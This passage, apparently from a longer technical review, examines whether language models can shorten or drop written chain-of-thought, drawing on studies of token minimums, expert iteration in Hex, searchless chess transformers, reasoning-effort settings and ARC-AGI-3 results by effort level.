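With the best value of τ for each question, this rule matched 90% to 97% of the results, depending on the model and the test. This is limited evidence for the rule because the researchers chose each τ after seeing the results it had to match. Questions that a model gets right under every instruction also fit the rule perfectly, but they provide no evidence about the effect of length.

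Average accuracy can rise smoothly with the token limit even if each question has a sharp minimum number of tokens it needs. Suppose five questions need at least 10, 40, 90, 150 and 300 tokens. A limit of 100 tokens gives 60% accuracy, and a limit of 200 gives 80%. With 500 questions, the steps are too small to see, so a smooth curve for a whole benchmark is no evidence that any single problem gets easier gradually.

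The researchers estimate that if GPT-4o wrote only the minimum needed for each question, it would average 24 tokens instead of 266 on GSM8K, and 172 instead of 635 on the harder MATH-500. No instruction is likely to achieve this, because the model would need the minimum for each question in advance. The researchers got much closer by asking for a direct answer first and requesting a full chain only if that answer was wrong, but this requires a perfect way to check answers.

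The minimum number of tokens also depends on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same on GSM8K (95% and 97%), but Haiku needed at least 42 tokens on average and Sonnet only 18. A better model can therefore need fewer tokens for the same problems, which is at least consistent with the idea that chains of thought can shrink by degrees.

### Training a model to write less

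Lee, Che and Peng changed only the instructions, so their minimums apply to models not trained to be brief. In *CIRF*, Lee, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models to replace each written step with a single new token that stands for a type of step, followed by the step's result if needed. To decide which results to keep, they repeatedly removed the one whose absence raised the model's error least, and stopped when any further removal would raise it too much.

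The step tokens were enough without any results in more than 70% of the examples. But on GSM8K word problems, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 6.5 points of accuracy when the researchers removed some of the results and 16.5 when they removed more. On a coin-flip tracking task, it lost about 21 points both times. Accuracy seems to fall gradually on word problems and all at once on coin flips, although two settings are too few to be sure.

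Chains can also be too long. Lee, Shen and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which accuracy first rose with the length of the chain and then fell. Part of the fall may only reflect harder questions, since models tend to write more on hard questions and get more of them wrong. But long chains do give a model more chances to make a mistake or abandon a correct answer.

Developers can discourage long chains with a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the model's reward for each token during training. If a right answer earns 1 point and each token subtracts 0.001, writing another 100 tokens raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The penalty removes text that adds little to accuracy, but on a hard problem it leaves the steps that the model still needs. The reward for brevity in Nanbeige's training had the same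 aim. A length penalty rewards the model for needing fewer steps but doesn't teach it how to do without them.

### Search that trains its own intuition

Game-playing programs went through a similar change years earlier, with search in place of written reasoning. A program can choose a move quickly, by running a neural network on the position, or slowly, by searching through possible continuations. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, combined the two in a method they call expert iteration:

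1. The network plays games to produce a large set of positions.
2. A search examines each position and finds better moves than the network would have chosen.
3. The network trains to predict what the search found.
4. The search uses the improved network to decide which moves to examine first, and the cycle starts again.

They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. At first, the search had no help from a network and ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. After training on 400,000 of the search's moves, a network that did no searching played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it.

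The researchers then gave the search the network's suggestions. If the network gives a move probability p, and the search has already tried that move n times, the move gets a bonus of

100 · p / (n + 1)

A move to which the network gives a probability of 30% starts with a bonus of 30, while the search's own estimate of the move lies between 0 and 1. After 99 tries, the bonus is only 0.3. The network's probabilities therefore determine where the search begins, and the results of the search gradually matter more. This guided search won 97% of its games against the original one, whereas doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

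The network's training target also mattered. One version learned only the move that the search finally chose, while another learned how often the search had tried each move. Both predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the second was stronger by about 50 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to win about 57% of games between them. It had learned which alternatives were nearly as good as the chosen move. Duan and colleagues trained their language model on the probability of every option for much the same reason.

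AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, uses the same kind of loop. It started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a strong chess program's search a transformer can learn. They took the positions from ten million human games and had the program, Stockfish, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken a single computer about 24 years.

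The largest model trained on these estimates has 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It takes a position and one possible move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, it runs once for each legal move, about 30 times on average, and plays the move with the best prediction. These runs don't depend on each other, so the longest chain of computation is still 16 layers.

| Player | Search | Elo | Puzzles solved |
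|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest model | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (its teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero's value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the model can't have memorized the solutions. Against people in fast online games, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. But it was 412 points below its teacher, a gap at which the weaker player scores about 9% of the points. In the games against people, when the model gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, the researchers checked this with Stockfish and let Stockfish choose among them, because the model sometimes switched between winning plans without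 completing any.

Making the model larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, but doubling the size after that added only 40. Among smaller models with equal numbers of parameters, accuracy on puzzles was 55% with 2 layers and 81% with 16, but didn't improve with 32. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is not yet possible and may need a different design.

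Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, has a network that is stronger without search than the one from Ruoss and colleagues. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a newer network for the same project that can recognize a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. According to Ruoss and colleagues, networks of this type outperform their own at a similar size and with less computation, thanks to features designed for chess.

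Leela's network without search is almost as strong as the earlier AlphaZero with search (2418 against 2470). Search still adds 440 points to Leela, about as much as the 478 it adds to AlphaZero, because a better network also makes the search better. If language models follow the same pattern, their direct answers could keep improving without making written reasoning unnecessary.

### How much training replaces how much search?

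Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much computation during play could be replaced by computation in training. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards of different sizes, then varied how much they searched on the largest board, from a single position to 512. For the same playing strength, ten times as much computation in training cut the computation needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

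At this rate, a player given about 35 times as much training could play equally well with 1/64 of the computation during play. This may be worthwhile for a program that plays millions of games, but not for one that plays a few. Jones expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than in training, and was surprised that the rate was so close to even. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network on all positions.

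Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength that might show a network discovering a key idea, and found none. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to part of these data and accurately predicted the effect of larger searches. But Elo is an average over many games, so, as with the smooth curves of Lee, Che and Peng, a network could learn each type of position suddenly and still improve smoothly overall. Jones adds that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), other researchers found that strength grows with training in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago, but that finding concerns only training, not the exchange with search.

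### Why games are a favourable case

Games suit this kind of distillation because their exact rules let a program work out what follows from a move, and the final result shows who won. Search therefore gives the network reliably better moves to copy, in as many positions as the developers have the computing power to search. When a language model writes a longer chain, by contrast, the extra steps may just continue an earlier mistake, and outside mathematics and programming there is often no automatic way to check the answer.

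The board also records intermediate results, much as written text does for a language model. After each move, the network gets a new position that contains the results of everything so far, and it can run again from the first layer. It never has to carry out a 40-move plan in one pass. A language model that must answer a 40-step problem without writing out the steps has no such record.

Finally, a network trained on one game always does the same task. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, even though AlphaZero's method works for both. Multiplication is also a single, uniform task, which is probably why stepwise internalization worked far better on it than on word problems.

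The distillation methods of Yu and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues each resemble one round of expert iteration, with written reasoning in place of search. In a second round, the improved model would reason in writing again, and then be trained to give the better answers directly. This can work only if the first round improves the direct answers and those improvements also help the model reason in writing. On GSM8K, distillation did not improve the direct answers of Yu and colleagues' model, so the first condition was not met.

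Developers now widely use reinforcement learning on written reasoning, which repeats a related loop many times. The model writes several chains for a problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The chains improve, but the model still writes them out before answering. To copy the game-playing programs fully, developers would also have to train the model to immediately give the answers it reached through chains, and then check whether better immediate answers lead to better chains.

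### One model with several speeds

Many language models already let users choose how much they reason. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a setting called reasoning effort, which guides how many hidden reasoning tokens a model writes before it replies. The settings can range from "none" to "xhigh", and within each setting the model writes less for simple tasks. Some newer models add "max", and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra covers "none" to "max" with a single set of weights.

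These settings show that one model can work at many speeds, but not that it has become faster at any problem. A model on low effort may write only the most useful part of its usual chain of thought. Tsilivis and colleagues' small models could write any part of a chain, depending on a hint, but they differed because their training also taught them to do the missing steps silently.

In *System-1.5 Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to vary the amount of computation within a single solution. Their model reasons with continuous thoughts, and a small router in each layer estimates whether the current thought needs more processing. If it doesn't, the thought skips the remaining layers. The next thought can then start from the layer where the previous one stopped, using the stored result, instead of from the first layer.

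To train the routers, the researchers divided written solutions into smaller questions. They labelled a step critical if it combined the results of other steps and non-critical if it could stand alone. In calculating 47 × 36, the products 282 and 1410 would be non-critical and their sum critical. The model first learned to replace written steps with continuous thoughts. The researchers then froze its main weights and trained only the routers and the small networks that handle early exits, so that non-critical steps exited early and critical ones went deeper.

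| Test | Written steps | System-1.5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 46.9% | 46.7% | 20 times |
| GSM-Hard | 38.3% | 38.3% | 12 times |
| StrategyQA | 47.6% | 48.6% | 56 times |

The model used two rounds of continuous thought on GSM8K, compared with 26 tokens for written steps. The StrategyQA scores are not evidence of reasoning, because its questions are yes-or-no and guessing would get about half right. The written-step score on GSM-Hard is surprisingly high for a small model. Solgi and colleagues got 20% from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

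Users can adjust how readily thoughts leave the stack and how many rounds the model runs. With the most frequent early exits and two rounds, the model solved 45.9% of GSM8K problems. With no early exits and 64 rounds, it solved 49.3%. Accuracy rose steadily between these settings, so the amount of computation can vary almost continuously, but 32 times as many rounds added only about three points.

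### What "none" means on ARC-AGI-3

The most striking scores by effort level come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, reports results for two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses the history when it gets long.

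| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model in the bottom row played almost perfectly with reasoning effort set to "none", but that setting probably didn't stop it from reasoning in visible text. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1, Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* defines "none" as performing no reasoning, which refers to the separate reasoning tokens. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, a reply can be free text that contains the name of an action, so a model could write out a plan before naming its move. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* doesn't list "none" among the settings for public users, and ARC Prize doesn't explain what the setting allowed in this test.

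Even a model that wrote only the names of its actions would get a new forward pass, and a new picture of the game, on every turn. The scores therefore don't measure no-CoT answering the way the time-horizon tests do, since those tests required Astra to give its whole answer at once.

On the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as it did at "low", which is hard to explain if effort simply adds useful reasoning. The most likely cause is how the harness handled memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action but kept its brief notes. Astra may have done its thinking at "low" in tokens that the harness discarded, and put more of it into the notes at "none".

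This can't be the whole explanation. If "none" produced no hidden reasoning, the Provider Adapter had none to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35% to 97%. Condensing the history instead of dropping its oldest part may have helped, since the model then keeps what it learned early in the game. ARC Prize uses single runs rather than averages, so the small differences in the right-hand column mean little. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and the test can no longer separate effort levels for the strongest models. The table does show that the effect of an effort setting depends heavily on what the model can retain between turns.

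### Telling a gradual change from a threshold

Average scores can't settle the question, so researchers would have to follow single problems. They could ask a model the same question many times with limits of 0, 10, 20 and 40 tokens of reasoning, and repeat this as its training continues. The two possibilities predict different results:

| What to measure on one problem | Gradual change | Threshold |
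|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer as the token limit rises | Climbs over a wide range | Jumps from near zero to near 100% |
| Fewest tokens needed as training continues | Keeps falling until it reaches zero | Stops falling at some length |

On the first measure, Lee, Che and Peng's results suggest a jump, but they recorded each answer only as right or wrong. When Subramani repeated the same chain question, Astra answered it correctly only some of the time. A model can therefore be partly able to answer a question immediately, and a minimum length is better understood as the point where success becomes likely.

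The second measure gives mixed results. Stepwise internalization removed every written step from nine-digit multiplication, but the same small model still needed some steps for eleven digits. The last steps may be the hardest to remove, because cutting a chain from two tokens to one takes away a much larger share of the available serial depth than cutting it from 500 to 499.

For some problems, a model's depth also predicts how far its chain of thought can be shortened. Suppose a solution has 30 steps that must be done in order and can't be merged, and each takes eight layers to compute. The solution then needs 240 layers in sequence. An 80-layer model would need three passes, so it would have to write at least two tokens before its answer. Training can't remove those two tokens, although adding layers or loops could. If the chain stopped getting shorter at about two tokens, depth would be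 the likely cause. If it stopped at 50, the model would still have unused depth, and a better training method might shorten the chain further.
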